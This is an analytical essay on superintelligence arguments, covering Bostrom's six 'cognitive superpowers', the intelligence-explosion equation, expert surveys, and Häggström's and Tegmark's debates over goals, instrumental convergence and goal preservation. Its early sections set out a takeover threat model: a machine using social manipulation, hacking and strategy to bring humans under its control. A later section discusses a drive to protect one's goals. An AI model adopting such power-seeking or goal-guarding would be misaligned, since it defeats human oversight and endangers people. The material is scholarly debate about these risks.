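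Speed is the easiest of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence to measure, because it only requires timing how long tasks take. Bostrom noted that electronic components can work ten million times faster than neurons, though fast components alone do not make a mind. He seems to have meant the collective form to be far better than existing organisations, a standard that rises whenever organisations improve.

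Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to define. It closely resembles Vinge's "strong superhumanity", and Grace did not think it obvious how to multiply such intelligence by a particular number. In her summary, a quality superintelligence need not be better than us at the things we can already do. A machine might then prove theorems that no mathematician can follow but still be bad at sales, so it would have quality superintelligence without meeting the general definition. Bostrom expected each form to lead to the others, since a mind that is very good in one way could build minds that are good in other ways. If he is right, such a machine would not fall short of the general definition for long, but his prediction does not resolve the mismatch between the two definitions.

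### The six superpowers

Bostrom was more specific about what a machine would need to take control. He listed six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to Grace's notes in *Superintelligence 8*, intelligence amplification lets a machine make itself more intelligent, and strategizing lets it reach distant goals and overcome opposition. A machine with one superpower may be able to acquire others. For example, one that is very good at AI research could build itself better social skills.

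The list supports the premise, which Bostrom left implicit in 2012, that the machine has the means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of his argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states the premise explicitly.

The list also makes the definition less important. A machine with all six superpowers could be useless at music and still be dangerous, so the argument does not need "virtually all domains". Anyone who finds "superintelligence" too vague can substitute the six skills. Several of them can be tested, for instance by checking whether a machine can break into a locked computer or earn money. It is harder to test whether the skills are strong enough. Good confidence tricksters are skilled at social manipulation, but not enough to conquer the world. Bostrom's argument requires a machine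 skilled enough to overpower everyone who resists, and no test of a single skill can establish that.

### Searle and the machine without motives

Bostrom deliberately left consciousness out of his definition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collected the relevant passages in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply to two of his critics. In one passage, Bostrom called his definition "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, such as the sting of a burn. In a footnote, he also declined to assume that a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. He believed it could, but considered the matter irrelevant to the book.

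John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, considered it decisive in his review of the book, "What Your Computer Can't Know", in the New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014. He distinguished things that exist whatever anyone thinks about them, such as a person's consciousness, from things that exist only relative to an observer. COVE's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)* gives his example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and prints 4. In Searle's view, the output means nothing until a person interprets it, so the computer has not really computed anything by itself.

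He applied the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Kasparov knew that he was playing chess and that a knight was threatening his queen. Deep Blue was not conscious of anything, so Searle denied that it had literally played chess. He argued that a malicious motive also requires consciousness, and that computers therefore "have, literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He concluded that they would not set out to destroy us on their own, but allowed that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight. People could misuse computers much as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactors, as Levine puts it in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*.

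The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) found Searle's review persuasive. But even if Searle is right about motives, his conclusion does not make anyone safer. MIRI asked readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. They would want to know where the knight tends to go and how good Deep Blue is at getting it there, and would not care whether the program meets someone's definition of a chess player. MIRI also gave a real example of software doing harm without intending to. In 2012, a fault in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm $440 million in forty-five minutes.

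Searle took a machine's goals to mean conscious wishes, while Bostrom meant only that the system reliably steers events towards some outcomes and away from others. MIRI complained that Searle never mentioned the passages where Bostrom said he was leaving consciousness aside.

MIRI conceded that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan as well as we do. In that case, a machine that planned that well would be conscious, and Searle would have to grant that its motives are real. His argument would be reassuring only if no machine could ever plan well enough to be dangerous, which is hard to defend given that Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without being conscious of anything.

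Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and the other critic MIRI's reply addressed, also believed that a dangerous machine would have to be malevolent. He thought that with spectacular luck we might have AI "with the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years, and that robots using it would be useful tools. Good had also used the lizard as a milestone, though he expected progress beyond it to be easy. Neither man had a test for whether a machine had reached that level.

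### An equation for the intelligence explosion

Where Good had been certain of an intelligence explosion, Bostrom tried to say what it would depend on, and wrote that

dI/dt = O/R

where I is the intelligence of a system, t is time, and dI/dt is the rate at which I increases. O is "optimization power", the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. R is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making it more intelligent by applying effort.

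Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, calls the equation "true by definition". It is like saying that a walker's speed equals his effort divided by the difficulty of the ground. If he slows down while trying just as hard, the ground must by definition have become more difficult. The equation predicts something only when combined with a claim about how O and R will behave.

Bostrom expected O, the effort applied to making a machine more intelligent, to increase. He thought machines would attract money and researchers as they approached human ability. A "crossover" would come later, after which the machine itself would contribute most of the effort to improve it. From then on, each gain in intelligence would also increase the effort available for the next gain.

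Bostrom considered how hard it would be to increase intelligence (R, for "recalcitrance") by each method. Better diet brings steeply diminishing returns, and organisations are hard to improve, since the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year despite enormous effort. He thought R might be low for AI, because a project might lack only one last insight, a machine that could read might quickly absorb the whole internet, and its owners could buy more hardware. He concluded that the "takeoff" from human-level machines to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not exclude decades or centuries.

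The machine's rate of improvement depends heavily on R, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a machine supplies all the effort for its own improvement, so that O equals I. It starts with an intelligence of 100 and a recalcitrance of 10, so it gains 10 points a year at first. R may then stay at 10, rise in proportion to intelligence (R = I/10), or fall as intelligence rises (R = 1,000/I).

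| Years passed | I if R is constant | I if R rises with I | I if R falls as I rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 165 | 150 | 200 |
| 9 | 246 | 190 | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 269 | 199 | 10,000 |

With constant recalcitrance, dI/dt is I/10, so growth is exponential and intelligence doubles about every seven years. When recalcitrance rises with intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and the machine gains 10 points every year. When recalcitrance falls, dI/dt is I²/1,000, so growth is faster than exponential and the formula gives infinite intelligence after ten years. No machine can have infinite intelligence, so the assumption about recalcitrance would have to fail before then.

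The shape of the curve also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, though this too is arithmetic and not a claim from the book. With constant recalcitrance, the machine's intelligence grows exponentially, from 100 to 200, 400 and 800 at equal intervals. Plotted on a logarithmic scale that counts doublings, the same growth is a straight line through 0, 1, 2 and 3.

Even the fastest machine in the table appears to improve steadily if we measure its time per puzzle. Let I be the number of puzzles it solves in an hour. At first it solves 100, or one every 36 seconds. The time per puzzle then falls by 3.6 seconds every year until it reaches zero in the tenth year.

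Changing the scale also changes R. If progress is measured in doublings, the machine with "constant" recalcitrance makes the same progress in each interval but puts in twice the effort of the one before, so its recalcitrance is rising. Calling recalcitrance constant or falling therefore describes nothing about the machine until someone chooses a scale.

A reader of Grace's notes raised a similar point in a comment, asking whether a more powerful computer is twice as smart because it calculates twice as many square roots, or smarter by a fixed amount because it forecasts the weather a few days further ahead. Bostrom had no answer to that question, though he did suggest, following Yudkowsky, that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. That comparison requires a common scale of intelligence, just as Hawking's later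 comparison with snails does.

However, measuring intelligence on a different scale would not change how much time people have to react. If a machine matches a competent programmer on Monday and can outwit every government by Friday, people have four days. Bostrom stated his takeoff speeds in minutes, months and decades, so the claim that most worries his readers does not depend on a scale for intelligence. It does require a clear description of the machine at the start and end of the takeoff.

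### Doubts about the explosion

Grace wrote out Bostrom's case for a fairly fast takeoff in ten steps, supplied the assumptions he had left unstated, and said she did not think it held. Her main doubt concerned the period before crossover, the point at which a machine contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else put together. To show how small the feedback could be before then, she imagined Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster. If its employees spend a couple of minutes a day searching, they save about 0.05 per cent of their working time, so they make the next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. Grace found little in the chapter to show that crossover is near.

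A commenter on her notes asks why a machine of human intelligence would still have the internet left to read, since its makers would surely have fed it the internet earlier to get it to that level. Developers of later language models did much the same by training them on vast amounts of text from the web. If the makers have already used up the easy gains, those gains cannot set off an intelligence explosion later.

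Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, called Bostrom's definition of superintelligence "provocative but fuzzy" and pointed out that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence (I), optimization power (O) or recalcitrance (R). He still found Bostrom's equation relating them useful for making intuitions explicit. He showed that if O and R both rise steadily with I, the growth of intelligence approaches a constant rate instead of exploding, much as in the third column of the table.

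Benthall overstated the point when he wrote that Bostrom never mentions the possibility of recalcitrance rising with intelligence. Bostrom expected diminishing returns from drugs, organisations and eventually even simulated brains. But for AI at about the human level, he expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall, and Benthall was right that the intelligence explosion depends on this.

To get round the fuzzy definition, Benthall replaced "intelligence" with prediction, a skill that statisticians understand well and that a machine needs for almost any goal. He modelled prediction with Bayes' rule:

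P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

The left side is the probability of a hypothesis H after the machine has seen the data D. It depends on P(H), the probability of the hypothesis beforehand, which statisticians call the prior, and on P(D|H), the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. Dividing by P(D), the overall probability of the data, makes the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one.

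Benthall identified four ways for such a machine to improve. It can apply the rule more accurately, until it applies it perfectly. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could also benefit from a better prior, but the prior is what the machine believes before it has evidence, so it cannot use intelligence to choose a better one. Finally, it can get better data, but only by observing or interacting with the world. A machine that only rewrites its own software will therefore reach limits, and will need outside hardware and data to go further. Benthall concluded that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to the control of data and computing hardware.

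The limits are real, but Benthall did not show that they are low. A machine might far surpass every human forecaster before it reaches its software limit. Bostrom also never required the machine to improve through software alone, since he listed more hardware and the contents of the internet as well. Benthall acknowledged that whether these become harder to obtain as a machine grows more intelligent depends on its surroundings, but he offered no measurements. He conceded that his reasoning was "not a decisive argument", although he described it in his subtitle as refuting Bostrom.

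*Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016) compares the intelligence explosion with the history of machine tools. Toolmakers long ago built tools that could make other tools more precisely than any human hand, and those tools made better ones in turn. This feedback really happened, though physical limits keep it from going on for ever. Engineers could follow it because precision is defined by tolerance, which is how far a part may depart from its intended size. Bostrom provided no similar definition for intelligence. According to the article, this left him free to combine different facets of intelligence in worst-case scenarios.

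Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reported related doubts from two other researchers. One of them, the economist Robin Hanson, argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental parts, so "there's no one place to improve it". If he is right, Bostrom's equation has a problem besides its missing units, because I and R each stand for many different things. One project would also struggle to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson's argument is weaker if some skills improve most of the others, as Bostrom believed AI research does.

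Yoshua Bengio shared Selman's worry about exponentially growing problems and suspected that AI research might run into a "wall". He noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. He presented the wall as a hypothesis and said nobody knew enough to do more than make informed guesses.

Brundage wrote that settling such disagreements would require "rigorous formulations of the nature of intelligence" and detailed accounts of how far it can be improved. He knew of no consensus on either. He also found Bostrom's policy proposals abstract. For instance, Bostrom wanted society to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but gave little guidance on which technologies belong in which group.

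His review was nevertheless largely favourable. He called the book by far the best work on the subject and thought that Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people can safely ignore the risks of AI for now. This praise is consistent with his criticism. Bostrom only had to make an intelligence explosion plausible to show that the danger deserves research, and missing definitions weaken that claim much less than they would weaken a forecast.

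### Asking the experts

In the book Bostrom also reported what AI researchers expected. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller had sent out a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013, and the figures in Muehlhauser's World Economic Forum article came from part of it. They needed definitions that people with very different opinions would accept. They wrote that it is unclear what constitutes intelligence and whether it can be compared as "more" or "less" along a single dimension, which is awkward for Bostrom because his own equation treats intelligence as a single number.

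Müller and Bostrom therefore settled on the definition that Muehlhauser later borrowed, in which "high-level machine intelligence" can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert objected that he could not say what a typical human is, though they persuaded him to answer. They later wished they had specified "most", since it could mean most kinds of profession or the jobs that most people do. Even so, it is much easier to imagine a test for this definition than for the book's, and a claim about the length of a takeoff can use it as the starting point. For the end point, they again asked about performance in most professions.

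They approached about 550 people in four groups, and 170 of them, or 31 per cent, replied.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
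| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

For the whole sample, the median year was 2022 for a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. These figures lean towards the views of people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, which were devoted to building such machines. Attendees supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Among the most cited authors, the median date was ten years later.

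Müller and Bostrom concluded that the experts think superintelligence is "likely to come in a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity". The first half of that conclusion overstates the estimates of the most cited authors in their survey. Those authors gave an even chance of high-level machines by 2050, and then an even chance of superintelligence within the next thirty years. Taken at face value, these estimates imply about a one in four chance of superintelligence by 2080, plus some additional chance from machines that arrive after 2050 and improve quickly.

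The people who did not answer may also have held different opinions from those who did. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused because he considered the questionnaire biased and any talk of imminent superintelligence misguided. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the majority who had not replied expected later dates, but three answers are far too few to tell.

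Bostrom himself thought the experts had put too little probability on late dates, but Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, still objected to his reliance on such surveys and organised another. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American association of AI researchers asked 193 of its fellows in March 2016 when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Eighty answered. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years" and 25 per cent chose "never". Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and presented the result as evidence that experts do not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

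Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most cited authors who answered him gave at least a 15 per cent chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Russell had told Etzioni "more than 25 years" but was still worried. They argued that, by Etzioni's logic, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that Bostrom had expressly said that his argument does not require a breakthrough to be near. FHI, Bostrom's institute, noted when it announced the article that Dafoe was a research associate there, so he was not a neutral judge. But readers can easily check the central point, that Etzioni did not ask about a threat, by reading his single question.

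Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that people should assess the risk of AI using data, and that his survey had provided some. The survey did provide data on dates, which roughly agree with Bostrom's.

The two surveys were also about different machines. Müller and Bostrom had asked about performance in most professions. Etzioni asked about a mind "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, social skills and "general wisdom". He attributed this definition to Bostrom's book, but it differs from the book's tentative one. Someone can measure how well a machine does a bookkeeper's job, but it is much less clear how to measure wisdom. Many people would also say that wisdom includes knowing which goals are worth having. A fellow who understood the word that way was estimating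 when a machine would have that knowledge, and so would not turn the Earth into paperclips.

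## Häggström, Tegmark and the charge of mere possibility

Most of Bostrom's critics had objected to the word "intelligence". Two later books, Olle Häggström's *Here Be Dragons* (2016) and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), shifted the dispute to what it means for a machine to have a goal, whose goals it should have, and whether anyone has evidence that a superintelligent machine is coming. Häggström is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, and Tegmark is one of the physicists who co-wrote the 2014 article.

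### A theory and its defender's doubts

AI is only one of the dangers Häggström's book covers. The philosopher Bergström (2016), reviewing the book in Swedish, also listed asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, nanotechnology and hostile aliens, and took its main message to be that such risks need far more research. Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute, who later ran a research programme on existential risk with Häggström, thought the book aimed for breadth more than detail.

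Häggström adopted the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses and called them the Omohundro–Bostrom theory. According to Bergström, he thought that general intelligence shows itself in solving many kinds of problems quickly and efficiently. This adds breadth to Bostrom's account of intelligence as skill at finding means. Häggström rejected Turing's test because an intelligent machine could fail it, and because simple programs with a stock of ready-made sentences had already fooled some judges. Bergström wondered how anyone would measure whether a machine was more creative than Einstein, and by how much.

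In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) warned that the framework's two theses lack the precision of mathematical theorems and predict only what might plausibly happen. Other researchers have since tried to prove theorems showing that artificial agents are likely to seek power. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges.

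Some of Häggström's doubts concern goals that refer to the agent itself and goals that are incoherent, both of which he discussed in an interview, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019). Bostrom's machine whose goal is to be stupid is an example of the first kind, since it cannot reach its goal and stay intelligent.

Häggström (2020), in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, raised another doubt by announcing an argument that an AI bargaining with other agents may gain by rewriting its own goals, for instance to make its promises or threats more believable. How it rewrites them would depend on its intelligence, so intelligence and goals would not vary independently. In a very competitive world, many AIs might end up with nearly the same goals. Häggström and his co-authors added that the argument does not weaken the case that AI is risky.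 Goals that help a machine bargain may still disregard human interests.

In 2015, before the book appeared, Häggström said he was "not 100% convinced" of the theory, but thought it was "pretty much [the] only game in town" for predicting what a superintelligent machine would do. The lack of a rival is a good reason to work on a theory, but only weak evidence that it is true.

### Tegmark's trouble with final goals

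Häggström based the book's section on the goals of a superintelligent machine partly on Omohundro's paper on drives and Tegmark's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Tegmark doubted one of the drives Omohundro described, the drive to protect one's goals.

Tegmark granted that it sounds plausible that an intelligent agent would keep its goals, since few people would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ if they knew it would make them want to kill their loved ones. But people do change their goals as they grow up and learn more, and he knew of no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence. He imagined an AI with the goal of getting as many human souls as possible into heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. As it learns how humans work, it discovers that souls do not exist. Its goal then refers to something that isn't real, and it is hard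 to say what the AI would do next.

His other example was contraception. Evolution shaped us to pass on our genes by giving us a desire for sex, but once people understood that sex leads to pregnancy, they found ways to have sex without conceiving. An AI might come to regard the goals its makers gave it in the same way.

If a machine may drop its goals as it learns, people cannot rely on it to keep the good ones. This possibility weakens the hope of building a friendly machine more than it weakens the fear of an unfriendly one.

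Tegmark also thought that the notion of a "final goal" was itself problematic. A chess program has a clear goal because the rules define when the game is over. He argued that a well-defined goal for the whole future of the universe would have to specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, and physicists are not sure that time has an end. Some quantities, such as entropy or the universe's capacity for computation, can probably be defined that exactly, but nobody has reason to want a machine to maximise them. Even maximising consciousness would go wrong, since it would favour ten billion people in agony over nine billion happy ones. Tegmark concluded that we know of no final goal that is both definable and desirable, and that a machine with a rigorously defined goal could probably pursue it better without us.

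One of the best-known warners himself complained about undefined goals a few months after the physicists' article. But he probably wanted too exact a definition. People spend decades pursuing wealth or fame without being able to say exactly what either is, and a machine pursuing "more paperclips" could do great damage before it came across an object that might or might not be a paperclip.

### Life 3.0

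In *Life 3.0* Tegmark defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. Because there are many goals, he thought there were many kinds of intelligence and that it made no sense to rank people, animals and machines by a single number. This view fits badly with Bostrom's equation for the intelligence explosion. Tegmark's definition, like Bostrom's, is entirely about means, and he did not say how complex a goal has to be.

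The book fills a gap in the physicists' article, which had not explained how better computation leads to greater intelligence. Tegmark argued that intelligence does not depend on the material it runs on. A wave can travel through water or air, and the same program can run on different chips. He thought that memory, computation and learning are likewise patterns that both brains and silicon can carry. If he is right, machines don't need living tissue to be intelligent, but this tells us little about how hard it is to find the right pattern. Impett complained in *Prometheus Wired*, a review for the *New Left Review*, that Tegmark "has no time for the computer engineer's practical difficulties" in building a superintelligence. Selman had made a similar point in his 2015 reply to the physicists, that what is possible in principle may still be out of reach.

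Tegmark described twelve possible futures rather than predicting extinction. They include a benevolent AI dictator, an AI that keeps some humans as if in a zoo, an "enslaved god" that people lock up and put to work, and a surveillance state that prevents anyone from building superintelligence. In another, machines replace humanity, but people accept them as worthy descendants, much as parents accept their children. No single event could refute such a wide range, though Tegmark was mainly asking readers which future they would prefer.

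Tegmark divided the problem of a safe superintelligence into three tasks: making the AI learn our goals, adopt them, and keep them. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible may arrive covered in vomit and chased by the police, because the car has not learned what he wanted. Learning our goals is not enough, since a burglar knows that the owner wants to keep her jewellery and takes it anyway. An AI that has adopted our goals may also lose them as it grows more capable, as in the example of the souls. The division is useful because a machine can succeed at one task and fail at the next. It assumes that the machine has goals, though, and Häggström and Tegmark meant slightly different things by "goals".

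### What has a goal

In Häggström's book, as Bergström reports it, a programmer gives an AI its final goals, which do not change afterwards. The AI chooses its own instrumental goals as ways of reaching them. Bergström doubted that human beings have final goals of this kind, and thought that if we do have final goals, they change. He also thought a robot's only "final goal" was to follow its program, so it was just obeying orders, however clever it seemed.

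Every computer program obeys its instructions, but that doesn't tell us what the program will do. Deep Blue obeyed its program and still beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which its programmers could not have done. Bergström's better question was whether Deep Blue could have thought of poisoning Kasparov's coffee. It could not, but a program that can send messages and spend money has more ways to win.

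Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom*, a hostile ten-part review of Häggström's book, attacked the distinction between final and instrumental goals. The reviewer argued that if you ask yourself why you have your final goal, you may well name another goal, which makes the first one instrumental. The reviewer added that some goals are both, such as walking to work for enjoyment and to save the fare, and that people sometimes give up long-held aims. The reviewer imagined an AI guarding nuclear missiles that realises they are "a really dumb idea" and launches them all into space.

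These objections weaken the idea of a single fixed final goal more than they weaken instrumental convergence. Someone whose goals overlap, support each other and change every few years still has a use for money, perhaps a greater one because he does not know what he will want next. The missile guard also needs some standard for judging missiles dumb. If it objects to them because they kill people, then guarding them was never its only goal.

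The reviewer argued more convincingly that self-improvement uses resources a machine could spend on its goal today, so a machine whose goal gives enough weight to the short term will not improve itself. This limits the convergence thesis to agents whose goals give weight to the future, and Bostrom's own argument for survival applies to the same agents. The review also called the paperclip story absurd because no competent programmer would let a program run without a limit, and a sensible one would cap the number of clips per day. Bostrom's defenders had already answered this with the example of a machine that recounts its million paperclips for ever, though that example assumes the machine never accepts near certainty as enough. In reply to a reader's comment, the reviewer conceded that the review would be the weakest instalment of the series.

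Tegmark used "goal" more loosely in *Life 3.0* than Häggström did. He counted behaviour as goal-directed if it is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause, whether or not anyone has written the goal down. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in this sense, and he remarked that a person being chased by one would not be comforted by the thought that machines can't have goals.

The difference matters for systems that nobody built around an explicit objective. A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learns mostly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Its makers score it during training but do not install a final goal such as "make paperclips", so Häggström's account does not apply to it directly, but Tegmark's does. If someone asks a language model to book a cheap flight, and it tries a second website when the first one fails, the easiest explanation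 is that it is trying to book the flight.

A system's goal of booking a ticket may disappear once the ticket is booked. The extinction argument requires a goal that lasts and is broad enough that taking other people's resources would help achieve it. We cannot tell whether a system has such a goal from Tegmark's definition or from how the system was scored in training. As his own example of contraception shows, training may have produced a system that cares about something other than what was scored.

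A reader of Häggström's blog once suggested that an AI whose goals come from its makers has no goals of its own. Häggström (2022), in *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, replied that by this standard humans have none either, since ours come from our genes, upbringing and surroundings. This is a good answer to the question of whether a goal must originate with an AI to be its own, but we still need a way to tell what an AI's goals are.

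### Whose goals

Tegmark's three tasks are to make AI learn, adopt and keep *our* goals, but people want different things. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Grba objects that *Life 3.0* treats ethics "selectively and superficially". Grba notes that Tegmark mentions obstacles to teaching machines even "kindergarten ethics", meaning basic rules, but does not discuss why human goals conflict. Tegmark admits that they do conflict and calls for a conversation across disciplines, but Grba complains that Tegmark avoids saying that this would involve dealing with existing inequalities of power.

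The complaint is fair, because an AI that learns a dictator's goals, adopts them and never gives them up would pass all three of Tegmark's tests. Tegmark was aware of the possibility, since the "enslaved god" in his scenarios does good or harm depending on who controls it. He also proposed principles that he thought most people could share, such as reducing suffering and respecting people's freedom to choose. But these conflict even in ordinary cases, such as when a motorcyclist won't wear a helmet, and the principles include no rule for who decides.

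According to Bergström, Häggström does not believe in objective moral truths, so he cannot hope that a sufficiently clever machine will discover the right values. Bergström asked how, in that case, Häggström knows that humanity's survival is desirable. Häggström does not need to know this, because a warning works if the people who hear it want to live, just as a doctor can warn a smoker about his lungs without proving that life is good.

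For the same reason, Grba's objection does not refute the argument that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. People who disagree about taxes and religion nearly all prefer not to be killed, and a machine that ignored this preference would be misaligned by almost anyone's standard. The objection does apply to anyone who claims to have solved the alignment problem, because they need to specify which humans' values the machine is aligned with and what happens when those humans disagree.

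### "Mere logical possibility"

In February 2017, two of Häggström's colleagues in Gothenburg raised a more basic objection. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) wrote in *AI Dangers* that much, if not all, of the argument for existential risk seems to rest on "mere logical possibility". They agreed that superintelligence is logically possible, but so are countless other threats. They argued that people need an estimate of the risk and an understanding of its causes to decide which threats to act on. Scientists had both of these for climate change and gene editing, but neither for superintelligence.

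Dubhashi and Lappin accused Bostrom and Häggström of "a striking lack of engagement with the present state of technology in AI". Recent advances had been in narrow tasks such as recognising images, and almost all had come from supervised learning, in which people label large numbers of examples for the machine to learn from. None of the algorithms improved itself in a loop of the kind Good had described. Copying the brain looked no more promising. Researchers had mapped essentially all the wiring of a nematode worm by 2006 but had learned little from it about how even that simple brain works. Dubhashi and Lappin judged the probability of a singularity to be "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and thought that people should worry about jobs instead.

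The charge of "mere logical possibility" is too harsh, since anything that doesn't contradict itself is logically possible. Bostrom and Häggström had stronger grounds than that. Brains show that matter can be intelligent, and the two had described several ways people might build something better. Dubhashi and Lappin were right, though, that none of this yields a probability.

Häggström had already heard the case at a seminar the two men gave in May 2016. He replied on his blog the month their article appeared. Häggström (2017) reported that all three of them accepted that superintelligence is possible in principle and disagreed only about whether people could achieve it within a century or so. He set out two hypotheses:

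- H1: superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not reach it by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
- H2: superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology can reach it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper had pointed out that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. Häggström thought his opponents were treating H1 like the claim about swans, as true until somebody built a superintelligent machine. He called this attitude "vulgopopperianism" and showed that the same reasoning could easily be used against H1. Someone who disliked H1 could insist on treating superintelligence as achievable until somebody proved that there was an insurmountable obstacle, and dismiss every lesser difficulty as showing only the "mere logical possibility" of H1. Häggström thought that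 neither side should put the whole burden of proof on the other.

Dubhashi had also sarcastically compared the danger to the chance that the particle collider at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments that this chance is small, and that nobody had done so for AI. Dubhashi asked whether he had to calculate the probability of every crazy scenario before he could call something else more pressing. He has a point, since nobody has time for that, but he and Lappin had called the probability of the AI scenario exceedingly small, and that claim needs as much support as the opposite one.

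A few months later, in *Singularities and Cognitive Computing*, Dubhashi (2017) argued instead that H1 and H2 are both too vague for anyone to give them meaningful probabilities, because superintelligence is "not clearly specified or defined". This is the most direct form of the complaint about undefined terms, but it is hard to reconcile with the February article, which had given an exceedingly small probability.

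Dubhashi also misread Häggström as giving each hypothesis a probability of 50 per cent. Häggström had said only that neither should be favoured at the outset, and had already described himself in Häggström (2013) as agnostic about the likelihood of an intelligence explosion. Dubhashi was also wrong to claim that the surveys Bostrom quoted do not separate active AI researchers from armchair philosophers. Müller and Bostrom's survey reported the most cited AI authors as a separate group.

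Häggström's hypotheses are vague, as he admitted, but they improve on Hawking's undated warning because people can check them in 2100. The condition "if allowed to continue unhampered" makes them harder to test, since somebody could blame a war or a regulation if the predicted AI had not arrived by then.

The most useful part of Dubhashi's paper is its account of what would count as evidence. A fundamental limit would be evidence for H1, but he knew of no convincing one. He even rejected the argument from exponentially growing problems that Selman and Bengio had used, because by that reasoning self-driving cars should have been impossible too. Technological progress and the state of the art would be evidence for H2. This test does not depend on an exact definition of superintelligence.

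*Communications of the ACM* had printed the February article next to a similar one by the AI researcher Alan Bundy, *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), and readers wrote in. Martin Smith granted that computing power alone does not produce intelligence. But he thought the field "may well be just one conceptual breakthrough away" from general intelligence, and that since nobody knew when it would come, studying the consequences was not premature. His estimate of one breakthrough is a guess, since nobody can count those still missing, but his conclusion depends only on the timing being unknown. Another reader, Myriam Abramson, complained that Bundy had judged the whole field by four narrow systems. Bundy replied that people too easily infer general success from spectacular success in a narrow area.

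### The premises of 2017 in 2026

Dubhashi and Lappin's claim about supervised learning was the first to become outdated. In a June 2017 paper, Dubhashi praised a program that had learned Go partly by playing millions of games against itself. Language models are now trained mostly on unlabelled text, with further training by trial and error, although people still write and rate examples for them.

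The leading systems can also do more kinds of task than Deep Blue, which only played chess. The same model can write a program, translate a letter and work on a mathematical proof. In his lecture *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, Häggström (2025) ranks AI as humanity's largest and most urgent question and cites two studies in *Nature* that suggest AI can outdo doctors at diagnosis. Bundy's warning about careless inference still applies, because a system that does many things well may fail at something a child can do. But his opponents can now point to these broader systems rather than extrapolate from a chess program.

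The self-improvement loop now exists in part. The AI company Anthropic claimed in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, but writing code is only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI systems research questions from unpublished papers. The systems did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. People are still involved, and nobody has shown that each round of improvement makes the next one faster, which Good's intelligence explosion requires.

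On jobs, Dubhashi argued in 2017 that "no task will be immune to automation". AI research is a task, so this view might have led him to expect machines that take it over and help to build better machines.

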